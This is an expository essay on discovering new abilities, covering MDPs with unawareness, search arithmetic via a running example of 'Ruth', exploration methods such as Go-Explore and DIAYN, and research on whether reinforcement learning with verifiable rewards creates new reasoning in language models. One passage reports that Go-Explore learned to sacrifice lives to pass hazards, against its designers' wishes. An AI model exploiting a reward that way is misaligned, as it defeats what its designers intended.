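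We could give more weight to goals that people or AI systems are likely to have, but we would have to choose those goals from what we know now, guessing what an ability will be good for before knowing what it is. Before anyone discovers an ability, the model may have no state for its results, in which case no reward function in *D* can give them a value. Ruth's model of her afternoon contains no state in which her phone has measured the table, so none of the goals in it are about measuring tables.

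## How likely must discovery be for search to succeed?

An agent can search for an action that is missing from its model, but it can't choose that action until it finds it. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) shows that, roughly, the search is sure to succeed eventually if the chances of success on each try add up to infinity. If the chances shrink so quickly that their sum is finite, the agent may search forever and find nothing, even if it knows that the action exists and what it is worth.

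### An agent that can explore

Their model starts from an ordinary MDP that contains every state and every action. The agent is aware of only some of these actions and can perform only those. In every state, it can also take an *explore action*, which may make it aware of a new action. It then has to try the new action to learn what it does. Exploring could stand for thinking during a game of chess, pressing buttons in a video game without reading the instructions, or looking for a new way to prove a theorem. Exploring never moves the agent to a different state, but it can leave the agent worse off, since a chess player who thinks without finding a move has lost time.

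The *discovery probability* D(*j*, *t*) is the chance that the next exploration in a state reveals a new action when *j* actions remain undiscovered there and *t* − 1 explorations have failed. For example, D(1, 5) is the chance of finding the one missing action on the fifth try, after four failures. Halpern and colleagues assume that D doesn't fall as *j* rises, because having more actions to find shouldn't make it harder to find one.

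D can rise, fall or stay the same as *t* increases. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone is more likely to find it with each spot she rules out, while someone who tests random possibilities and forgets the results always has the same chance. Halpern and colleagues expect the chance to fall for a mathematician looking for a proof. A good reason to expect this is that people try their easiest ideas first, so a proof that exists but hasn't been found after a hundred attempts is probably a hard one. Halpern and colleagues' own reason is that she will increasingly believe that no proof exists, which doesn't quite work because D(*j*, *t*) is already conditional on there being *j* things to find.

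Halpern and colleagues set aside agents that don't suspect they are missing anything, since such agents have no reason to explore. Their results apply to Ruth when she is searching for a combination, but not before it occurs to her that there might be a safe behind the wardrobe.

### Three searches for one missing action

Suppose Ruth earns £50 a day selling bread at the market. She knows for certain that there is exactly one better way to make money there and that it would earn her £100 a day, but she has no idea what it is. Each evening she spends thinking about it is one exploration. Her chance of still not having found it after *t* evenings is the product of her chances of failing on each of them:

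> (1 − D(1, 1)) × (1 − D(1, 2)) × … × (1 − D(1, *t*))

If she has a constant 1 per cent chance each evening, this product is 0.99 to the power *t*. It first drops below 10 per cent after 230 evenings.

If her chance of success on evening *t* is 1/(*t* + 1), it starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/3, then 1/4. Her chances of failing are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Her chance of failing on all of the first *t* evenings is the product of these, which is 1/(*t* + 1) because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. She therefore has a 90 per cent chance of success within 9 evenings and a 99 per cent chance within 99.

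Halpern and colleagues' example of a hopeless search uses a chance of discovery of 1/(*t* + 1)², which starts at 1/4 and falls to 1/9, then 1/16. Most of the terms cancel again, but the chance that Ruth has still found nothing is (*t* + 2)/(2(*t* + 1)), which is always greater than 1/2. Her chance of success therefore never reaches 50 per cent, however long she searches, and her expected earnings can't exceed £75 a day.

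| Chance on try *t* | Found within 1 try | 9 tries | 99 tries | 230 tries | 999 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 8.6% | 63% | 90.1% | 99.996% |
| 1/(*t* + 1) | 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 1/(*t* + 1)² | 25% | 45% | 49.5% | 49.8% | 49.95% |

Each of the two formulas corresponds to a natural kind of ignorance. Suppose Ruth's chance of success is the same every evening, but she doesn't know what it is and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *t* − 1 failures, her chance on the next evening is 1/(*t* + 1). Now suppose there is also a 50 per cent chance that the answer is something she could never think of at home, such as a trick that depends on another trader's secret. Her overall chance of failing for *t* evenings becomes 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/(*t* + 1) = (*t* + 2)/(2(*t* + 1)). A search therefore has some chance of never succeeding if its chances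 have a finite sum and none of them equals 1.

A search that is certain to succeed eventually can also take too long to be worth committing to. With a constant 1 per cent chance, Ruth would need 100 evenings on average. With a chance of 1/(*t* + 1), she would usually finish much sooner, but a few very long searches would make her average number of evenings infinite. If each evening cost her even a pound, her average cost would be infinite too, so she shouldn't promise to continue until she succeeds.

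### What no algorithm can guarantee

An agent *learns to play near-optimally* if its average reward eventually comes as close as we like to the best it could earn with all its actions, with as small a probability of failure as we like. Halpern and colleagues prove two main results:

- If D(1, *t*) is always below 1 and its sum over all *t* is finite, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal play whenever the missing actions could improve on the known ones.
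- If the sum is infinite, an algorithm they call URMAX learns to play near-optimally.

They use D(1, *t*) because a state with only one missing action is the hardest to search. When there is only one state and the agent knows that *j* actions are missing, their impossibility result uses D(*j*, *t*) instead.

The sum matters because 1 − *x* is never greater than e^(−*x*). If *S* is the sum of the discovery probabilities so far, the chance that every try has failed is therefore at most e^(−*S*). This chance is at most about 10 per cent once *S* reaches 2.3, and it shrinks towards zero if *S* grows without limit. If *S* levels off, the chance of failure levels off above zero. For discovery probabilities of 1/(*t* + 1)², the sum approaches about 0.645. The general bound in the proof then gives at least a 47 per cent chance of never finding the action, and the exact chance is 50 per cent.

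Requiring D(1, *t*) to stay below 1 excludes searches that are bound to finish. If Ruth tries the thousand combinations of her three-digit safe in order and the first 999 fail, her chance of success on the last one is 1.

The impossibility result holds even if the agent knows every state, the total number of actions, the effects of its known actions and the highest possible reward. Halpern and colleagues give the example of proving that P ≠ NP, an open problem in computer science. A mathematician may know exactly how much a proof would be worth to her, but that doesn't help her find one.

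### How URMAX searches

URMAX is based on RMAX, an algorithm by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz for agents that know which actions they can take but not what those actions do. RMAX treats any action it hasn't tested enough as if it led to the highest possible reward forever, so it keeps planning to try those actions. It then replaces its optimistic guesses with the results it observes.

URMAX treats exploring with the same optimism, but only up to a limit. Once it has explored a state *K*₀ times, it sets the reward for exploring there to minus infinity and never does so again. *K*₀ is the smallest number of tries for which

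> D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + … + D(1, *K*₀) ≥ ln(4*N*/*δ*)

where *N* is the number of states and *δ* is the probability of failure that the user will accept. If Ruth has one state and accepts a 10 per cent risk, the right-hand side is ln 40, or about 3.69. She would need 369 evenings with a constant 1 per cent chance, but only 60 with a chance of 1/(*t* + 1). Both are more than a 90 per cent chance of discovery requires, because URMAX reserves most of the permitted 10 per cent for other errors, such as misjudging what an action does.

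The algorithm doesn't need to be given the number of states or actions. It starts with low values for both and keeps raising them. Between rounds, it runs the best policy found so far, and does so long enough that poor results in the next round hardly affect its average.

The time this takes depends on how fast the sum grows. If it grows at least as fast as a logarithm, as it does for 1/(*t* + 1), URMAX needs time polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/*δ*. If it grows only like the logarithm of a logarithm, the time can be exponential. When the sum after *T* tries is ln(ln *T* + 1), a 90 per cent chance of discovery takes roughly 8,000 tries, but a 99 per cent chance takes about 10^43.

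Even a search that meets the faster standard can take too long to be useful. Ruth would meet it by entering random codes into her twelve-digit safe, because each try has the same one-in-a-trillion chance of success and the sum of those chances over endless tries is infinite. She would probably need tens of thousands of years to open it. Halpern and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn to fly a helicopter in polynomial time by testing controls at random, because the number of possible controls is finite once they are divided into discrete steps. This is true, but polynomial time can still be too long to be practical.

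### When the agent doesn't know how much there is to find

Halpern and colleagues also show what can go wrong if discovery gets harder as the number of missing actions rises. They imagine a family of games in which game *i* has *i* actions, paying 1, 2, 3 and so on up to *i*. The agent starts with none of these actions and doesn't know which game it is in. When *j* actions are left to find, the probability of discovery on attempt *t* is 1/(*t* + *j*), so the chance that the first *t* attempts all fail is *j*/(*t* + *j*).

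If the agent knows that there are at most 100 actions, and any are still undiscovered, the probability of 900 failures in a row is at most 10 per cent. After that many failures, it can therefore stop with some confidence. Without a known limit on the number of actions, no number of failures justifies that confidence. If the agent gives up after *t* failures and at least 9*t* actions were still undiscovered, it had at least a 90 per cent chance of failing that many times in a row. The best undiscovered action could give ten times the reward of anything the agent has found. The same is true of any larger multiple, so the possible loss has no upper limit.

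Halpern and colleagues conclude that this agent can't be sure of doing well no matter how many times it explores. That is true for any number of tries fixed in advance. But in any single game with a finite number of actions, the sum of 1/(*t* + *j*) is still infinite, so an agent that kept exploring now and then would eventually find everything. It would still never know when it could safely stop exploring.

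### A robot learns to walk

In *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020) applied the model to a simulated humanoid robot about 45 centimetres tall. The robot had to get from the centre of a circular arena to its edge, five metres away, by any kind of movement. Each action was a sequence of four poses that took about half a second. With two possible positions for each of six leg joints, there were about 17 million actions, and with three positions there were about 282 billion. Most of these made the robot fall over. An action counted as useful if it moved the robot without a fall, and exploring meant looking for useful actions.

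| Search | Useful actions found in 24 hours | Best average distance per action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force, two positions per joint | 131 | 4.3 cm |
| Brute force, three positions per joint | 89 | 6.8 cm |
| With hints from a human expert | 180 | 8.4 cm |

The robot's best gait moved it backwards. For comparison, Rong and colleagues had the robot try random sequences of actions for 24 hours, and it never got further than 34 centimetres before falling.

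Rong and colleagues' figures show that the robot found fewer useful actions when its joints had more possible positions (89, down from 131), although they write that it found more. The drop isn't surprising, because the set of possible actions was about 17,000 times larger and the robot had no more time to search it. The best actions it found were better than before, though.

The expert gave a rough order for moving the limbs and a ready-made action for standing up, and suggested that the mirror image of a useful action is probably useful too. The expert also recommended finer control of the ankles, which changed the set of actions the robot was searching and so weakens what otherwise looks like good evidence for the value of hints. Each result also comes from a single run, so luck could explain some of the differences. When the expert gave bad hints, the robot did worse than with brute force.

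In the theory, a teacher keeps the discovery probability from falling below a fixed level. The sum is then infinite, so Ruth cannot get stuck forever. Rong and colleagues prove that the learning time then depends on the number of useful actions instead of the number of possible ones. This makes learning much faster when nearly all possible actions end in a fall.

### When exploring is dangerous

Exploring in these models can waste time, but it can't hurt the agent, because it leaves the state unchanged. This assumption fits a simulated robot, which can fall repeatedly without breaking. Rong and colleagues define "useless" actions to include those that destroy the robot, and a real robot that looked for these by trial and error would be destroyed before it found many.

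In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider agents that have only one life and can't rule out any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, it eventually does as well as anything could from its current position. This is a weaker standard than it sounds, since an agent in a pit with no way out meets it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter had shown that strongly asymptotically optimal agents are possible by presenting one in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019).

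Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any event, this kind of agent will almost surely reach a point where the event has either happened or become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent eventually either gets destroyed or loses any real chance of destroying itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power before it no longer had the capacity to do itself fatal harm. They point out that even a pen gives a person that capacity.

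The first step in the proof is to show that the agent must try everything. Suppose it keeps getting the opportunity to carry out some plan, but stops after ten attempts. There is a possible environment that has been exactly like the real one so far, but where an eleventh attempt would bring the highest possible reward forever. The agent can't tell the two apart without an eleventh attempt, so it must make one to do well in both. The same is true of every later attempt. This argument assumes that the real environment doesn't already offer near-maximal rewards forever, since otherwise the agent would have nothing better to look for.

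The second step applies the arithmetic of discovery to the agent's destruction. If destruction remains accessible, some plan has at least a fixed chance of causing it whenever a certain kind of opportunity comes up. The agent will carry out that plan infinitely often, so its destruction is as certain as Ruth's success when her chance stays at 1 per cent. If the plan is fatal 1 per cent of the time, the agent has a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed within 230 attempts.

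Few real agents would search this thoroughly. Commenting on a forum post about the paper *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader argued that he could do very well without exhaustive exploration because he knew the laws of physics wouldn't change tomorrow. Cohen replied that the reader was only "pretty sure" of that, and that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty we still have to give up some knowledge or risk destroying ourselves. I think the reader has a point, because the theorem covers only agents that are guaranteed to do well in every computable environment. But an agent that gives up this guarantee may miss something good. As a child, one of the paper's authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and although he never tried, it bothered him that he might be missing out.

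Cohen and colleagues show how a Bayesian agent could make the same decision. It can always take a safe action that gives a reward of 1/2. A second action gives nothing until some unknown date and then a reward of 1 at every step, but there is a 50 per cent chance that this date will never come. With a discount rate of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start and switching to the safe action if it fails is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always taking the safe action. But if the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the date will never come is 102/103, and another try is no longer worth the lost reward. The agent is probably right to stop, but there is about a 1 per cent chance that the second action would eventually have doubled its reward per step.

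Another solution is to have someone else explore. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which sometimes lets a mentor choose its actions and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn a lot. They prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking for help falls towards zero. They tested it in a simulated grid with rewards and inescapable traps, where the mentor knew how to avoid the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than the mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It asked for help on about 7 per cent of its steps. Mentee can still fall into a trap when it acts on its own, and its method works only if the mentor is trustworthy. It also explores only what the mentor's choices or its own pursuit of reward lead it to.

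### Measuring power by search

We can use the discovery probability to measure power as the search view understands it, but the result depends heavily on the deadline. For the first 67 evenings, Ruth is more likely to have succeeded with a chance of 1/(*t* + 1)² than with a constant 1 per cent. From the 68th evening on, the constant chance is better. If she has only a month, she should prefer the search with the falling chance, even though it may never succeed and fails the condition for near-optimal play.

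Danger limits what an agent can find, much as a finite sum does. Suppose each try has a 1 per cent chance of revealing the missing action and a 0.5 per cent chance of destroying the agent. The probability that the agent finds the action before it is destroyed is then 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 67 per cent, and more time can't raise it. A measure that counted only the agent's ability to find things would put the probability at 100 per cent.

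The discovery probability describes one way of searching, so the theorem's "no algorithm" covers only algorithms that use the same explore action with the same chances. Ruth can't expect more than £75 a day if all she does is think at home in the evenings, but she could also ask the other stallholders, take a course or spend a Saturday watching what sells. If she can improve her way of searching, she has more second-order power than her original chances suggest. To model this, we would need to know how likely she was to think of a better method, which is another discovery probability and probably a harder one to estimate.

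## Does reinforcement learning discover new abilities or unlock existing ones?

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned them. Programs that started with no skill at a game have found good strategies this way, so the method can produce new abilities. Researchers disagree about whether it does so in language models, which learn from an enormous amount of text before reinforcement learning begins. The rewards may only make these models better at using abilities they already had.

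### Three ways to explore

An agent that always takes the action with the best record so far is *exploiting* what it knows. Suppose a program can play either of two slot machines. The left one always pays £1. The right one pays £10 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of £5. The program tries each machine once, and the right one pays nothing. From then on it plays only the left one, because its average winnings are £1 there and £0 on the right. It never tries the right one again, so it never learns that the right one pays more on average.

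The simplest remedy is to act at random occasionally. If the program picks a machine at random on 5 per cent of its turns, it will play the right one about once every forty turns and soon correct its mistake. Random action works badly when a reward comes only after a long series of correct moves. If a game requires twenty correct moves in a row and offers two options per move, random play succeeds about once in a million attempts.

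*Novelty bonuses* give the agent an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. A common version adds *β*/√*n* to the ordinary reward, where *n* is the number of times the agent has visited the current state and *β* sets how much novelty counts. If *β* is 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. This gives the agent a reason to go somewhere new before it has found any ordinary reward there. In a game with too many possible screens to count visits, programmers have to estimate novelty, for example by measuring how badly the agent predicts the next screen. But a television showing random static stays unpredictable however long the agent watches it, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors may keep watching instead of exploring.

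*Go-Explore* (2019) introduced a method that keeps the agent from losing track of promising places:

1. Remember the states the agent has visited and how to get back to them.
2. Choose a promising state and return to it without exploring on the way.
3. Explore from there, and add any new states to the list.
4. Once the agent has found a good solution, train a policy to imitate it until the policy can perform it reliably.

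In the game with twenty correct moves, an agent that could save its progress after each one would need an average of forty attempts, two per move, instead of about a million. But it would have to recognise each correct move as progress, and returning to a saved position is much easier in a simulator than in the real world.

Go-Explore was tested on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is hard to explore because rewards are rare. Without any knowledge of the game from its programmers, it scored over 43,000 points, almost four times the previous best. With such knowledge, it averaged over 650,000. A later version, described in *First return, then explore* (2020), beat the human record of 1.2 million. Because losing a life carried no penalty, this version also learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards, which its designers didn't want. It often reached the treasure room with no lives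 to spare, and a bug in the software then stopped it from moving to the next level. The researchers solved this by ending each game at the first death.

Exploration can also do without the game's rewards. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, trained simulated robots to develop skills that an observer could tell apart. At the start of each attempt, the system gives the robot a random skill number, say from 1 to 8. A second program watches where the robot goes and guesses the number. The robot's reward is

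> log *q*(*z* | *s*) − log *p*(*z*)

where *z* is the skill number, *s* is the state the robot has reached, *q* is the probability that the guesser gives to the right number, and *p* is the probability of that number before anyone watches. With eight equally likely skills and logarithms to base 2, the robot gets a reward of 3 when the guesser is certain and right, and 0 when the guesser has learned nothing. The robot therefore has to behave differently for each number. The method also encourages it to act as randomly as it can while following each skill, which keeps the skills from becoming eight slightly different ways of standing still.

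The robots learned skills such as walking and jumping. In several standard tests, one of the skills solved the task even though the robot had never received the task's reward. But the formula has the same weakness as empowerment. It rewards skills for being distinguishable, so a robot could do well by learning eight useless poses.

Other agents can also give an agent a reason to explore. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek in a space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers then learned to use ramps to get over the walls, which gave the hiders a new problem to solve. Baker and colleagues counted six phases of strategy. The designers hadn't foreseen some of the moves, such as seekers climbing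 onto a box and riding it across the floor to a shelter.

The agents received no reward for using tools. They could push objects from the start, but they had to discover what pushing a ramp against a wall would let them do. Baker and colleagues also found that competition led to more human-relevant skills than *intrinsic motivation* methods such as novelty bonuses did.

### Checkable rewards and pass@k

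A language model writes its answer one piece at a time and chooses each piece partly at random, so its answers to the same question can differ. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains the model on questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known solutions or coding tasks with tests. The model generates several answers to each question, and the program gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely.

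A common method called GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group:

> advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. As with the program that never returns to the right-hand slot machine, training can't reinforce a solution that the model never tries.

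To find out whether training has added an ability, researchers need to know what the model could do before. A single attempt is a poor test, because a model might fail once and succeed on the fiftieth try. They therefore measure *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

> pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a pass@1 of 1 per cent. Its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct, is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92 per cent. In practice, researchers don't know the true success rate, so they estimate pass@*k* by generating a batch of answers and calculating what fraction of the possible selections of *k* answers include a correct one. If one of four answers is correct, half of the possible pairs include it, so the estimated pass@2 is 50 per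 cent.

Averages over many problems can rank two models differently depending on *k*, the number of tries allowed per problem. Suppose one model has a 1 per cent chance of solving any problem on each try, while another has a 90 per cent chance on 60 per cent of the problems and no chance on the rest. With one try per problem, the first model solves 1 per cent of the problems on average and the second solves 54 per cent. With 256 tries, the first solves 92 per cent and the second solves 60 per cent.

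### When the original model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared models before and after RLVR. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of maths problems. They also tested models on programming and on maths problems with pictures. The trained models did better with only one or a few tries at each problem, but the original, or *base*, models usually caught up and overtook them within tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more than the trained one at 128 tries.

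Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 themselves and followed its progress. These are its results on 821 competition problems that it hadn't trained on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's chance of solving a problem on the first try, but reduced the number of problems it could solve at least once in 256 tries. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, the base model solved 23 and a trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ways of reasoning.

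This result could reflect lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 64 per cent chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems. In five of the six clear cases, the base model had reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once. They also found the same overall pattern in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests.

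Their figures support a weaker conclusion better than the general one. They tried six training algorithms. After a shorter period of training, models trained with three of them scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 tries on the problems in the table, and all six did on an easier set. The clear losses came with longer training. The search was also fairly small. The model trained on 2,000 problems and made eight attempts at each of 128 problems per step, so it made roughly 230 attempts at each problem in 450 steps. The base model got about as many tries in the test, so it isn't surprising that training found little that the base model couldn't.

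A later experiment with a smaller model also supports the idea that training mostly improves reliability. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 stages of training on school maths problems. Its first-try accuracy rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent. The share of problems it could solve in 256 tries rose from 94.5 per cent in the base model to 96.9 per cent, though there was little room for improvement. They also trained simple classifiers to detect reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity. The classifiers worked about equally well at every stage, so training doesn't seem to have given the model a clearer internal representation of mistakes.

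By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that a model could gain new ways of reasoning by imitating a stronger one. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 beat the base model however many tries each was given. A teacher can supply solutions that the student would almost never produce alone, much as the expert's hints helped the simulated robot find useful movements.

### Searching for longer, or in better places

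*ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that Yue's pattern doesn't hold if training goes on for long enough. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) summarises the claim as saying that prolonged training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model can't solve even with extensive sampling. In a separate report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU hours on maths, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The model's first-try scores rose by 14.7 per cent in maths and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles. Higher first-try scores could reflect either new abilities or more reliable use of existing ones, but the large gap between the two gains suggests that results from maths alone may not generalise to tasks where the original model is weak.

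In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) question whether a fall in pass@256 shows that a model has learned nothing new. If a model gets one of its eight training attempts at a problem right, its success rate is probably high enough that 256 tries would almost always include a correct answer, so more training on that problem can't raise pass@256 much. But it can make the model favour a few familiar kinds of solution and lose the unusual ones that it needs for other problems. In their experiment, training for 20 passes through the data instead of 5 raised pass@1 only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

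Chen and colleagues also tracked individual problems. Some that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but more stopped being solvable. Some of these changes may be due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in 500 tries on average has a 60 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the problem could look unsolvable in one test and solvable in the next even if the model hadn't changed.

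The result of their other experiment is harder to explain by luck. They updated the model only on problems where all eight of its attempts had failed, and its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. With no successes to reinforce, the updates could only make the failed answers less likely. GRPO's formula would have produced no update. Ruling out bad answers seems to have made good ones more likely, just as each wrong combination Ruth tries on her safe makes the remaining ones more likely to be right.

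Cai and colleagues instead gave the model a little help with problems it couldn't solve. In each of three rounds, they tested it with 256 tries per problem and chose 20 problems that were just within or just beyond its reach. A teacher model wrote worked solutions to these, and the original model learned from them before ordinary RLVR. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Yue and colleagues could fairly reply that the new ideas came from the teacher. Even so, a few dozen worked solutions had a large effect, so these models were probably close to solving many more problems than they could alone.

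### Putting old skills together

Neither Yue's experiments nor the replies to them can fully rule out that a model met similar problems in its original training text. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing new skills. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of characters, for instance by reordering or removing some, and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does. Then they trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of another, without giving it definitions or worked solutions. Finally, they tested the model on functions it hadn't practised combining.

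After practising on pairs of functions with reinforcement learning, the model solved about 30 per cent of problems that combined three functions, up from 5 per cent, and 15 per cent of those that combined four, up from 1 per cent. Practising single functions barely helped with either. When the model instead trained on the same pairs by *rejection fine-tuning*, imitating its own correct answers, it never solved more than 2.6 per cent of the three-function problems. The new skill also carried over to a number puzzle called Countdown, but only if the model had already learned the puzzle's basic moves.

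An average success rate of 5 per cent doesn't by itself rule out unlocking, because a model that solved every three-function problem 5 per cent of the time would solve nearly all of them at least once in 256 tries. But Yuan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning substantially raised pass@k on difficult combinations, where the original model scored close to zero. They suggest that tests mixing easy and hard problems can hide this progress, because on the easy ones training only makes the model more reliable.

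Other experiments on combining skills give less encouraging results. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two maths skills separately usually failed problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a lack of combined problems in training, and *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also recommends training on combined tasks, which improves the separate skills too. But a lack of combined problems can't be the whole explanation, because in *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had the individual skills practised problems with three to five parts, and reinforcement learning helped only if they had already studied some two-part examples.

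*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, by Ma and Anand, reports a similar result from a programming task with 119 basic operations. Their models learned from a few well-chosen examples how to combine operations. Reinforcement learning preserved this ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations.

The results may differ because of how hard the first practice problems were. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which the model could probably solve often enough to earn some rewards. A model that goes straight from single skills to problems with three or more parts may fail every attempt, leaving GRPO nothing to reinforce. This would fit both sets of results, but it doesn't explain why Ma and Anand's models, which could already combine operations, got no further.

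### New shortcuts

Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, which let them check every step of its work. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another might turn "bc" into "a". The model had to reduce a long string to a single letter in at most 256 tokens, too few for the ordinary step-by-step solution to a hard problem. To solve a hard problem, it needed a shortcut, such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

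Given 1,024 tries at each problem, the base model solved 17.5 per cent of 80 test problems and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 tries. It first got better at the ordinary rules, and only much later began to combine several steps into one. It then reused these shortcuts on new problems.

Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster than GRPO at first but then stopped helping. It trains the model to copy everything in a successful answer, including invalid steps that happened not to matter. GRPO also trains on failed answers, so it discourages steps that often appear in them. Both methods led the model to try many shortcuts, but after rejection fine-tuning most of them were invalid.

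The result also held for Qwen3-4B, a language model that Abdulsalam and colleagues trained to simplify logical circuits. It had seen single steps but none of the shortcuts they were testing for. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for the ordinary method, with 16 tries per problem. The starting model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 tries per problem. On seven of nine circuits, the trained model correctly used a kind of shortcut it had never needed in training.

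This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build a procedure that the original model almost never used. But the hard problems were hard mainly because of the limit on length, and with more room the original model might have solved many of them one step at a time. The new ability is therefore a faster method, which is still valuable within that limit.

The small model also developed few shortcuts later if its original training had mostly shown it isolated simplifying steps instead of several in a row, even when the total number of such steps was about the same. Abdulsalam and colleagues describe the original model as providing ingredients from which reinforcement learning builds procedures. Two models that both fail a problem 1,024 times can therefore differ in how easily they learn to solve it.

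### What counts as new?

Yue and colleagues treat a solution as already within a model's reach if the model produces it in a realistic number of tries, up to about a thousand. Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a novel strategy that combines existing abilities to solve problems the model couldn't solve before. By this definition, a model can gain a new skill even if it already had all the parts, just as Ruth could learn to make an omelette when she already knew how to break eggs and use a pan.

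Studying models' internal features hasn't settled the question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features that had no measurable connection with reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. Many other features linked to reasoning were present from the start and only became stronger. The 13 may be new, but any of them could have existed earlier and served another purpose.

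Nor can we require that the original model had no chance at all of producing the solution. A language model usually gives every possible next piece of text some probability, however small, so with enough tries it would eventually write any proof or program of a given length. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing text at random would succeed in an astronomically large number of tries. If a tiny chance were enough for an ability to exist, training could never create one. This is the inclusive view again, on which Ruth can already open any safe whose keypad she can reach. (Common settings do exclude the least likely pieces of text. Yue and colleagues used one of these, so some answers really were impossible in their tests.)

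*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models seem to gain new abilities when they get more accurate at steps they could already do, because errors compound over a long chain of reasoning. If a problem takes twenty steps and a model gets each right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a million tries. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 96.6 per cent, it solves the problem half the time, without having learned any new steps.

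Raising a model's success rate from one in a million to one in two is, for practical purposes, a discovery. The original model would need about 690,000 tries for an even chance of one success. At a minute per try, that would take more than fifteen months, and someone would still have to find the correct answer among all the wrong ones. A 1 per cent success rate, which gives a high pass@256, is almost as good as having the ability if there is a reliable checker and each attempt takes little time and compute, but it may be of little use if nobody can check the answers.

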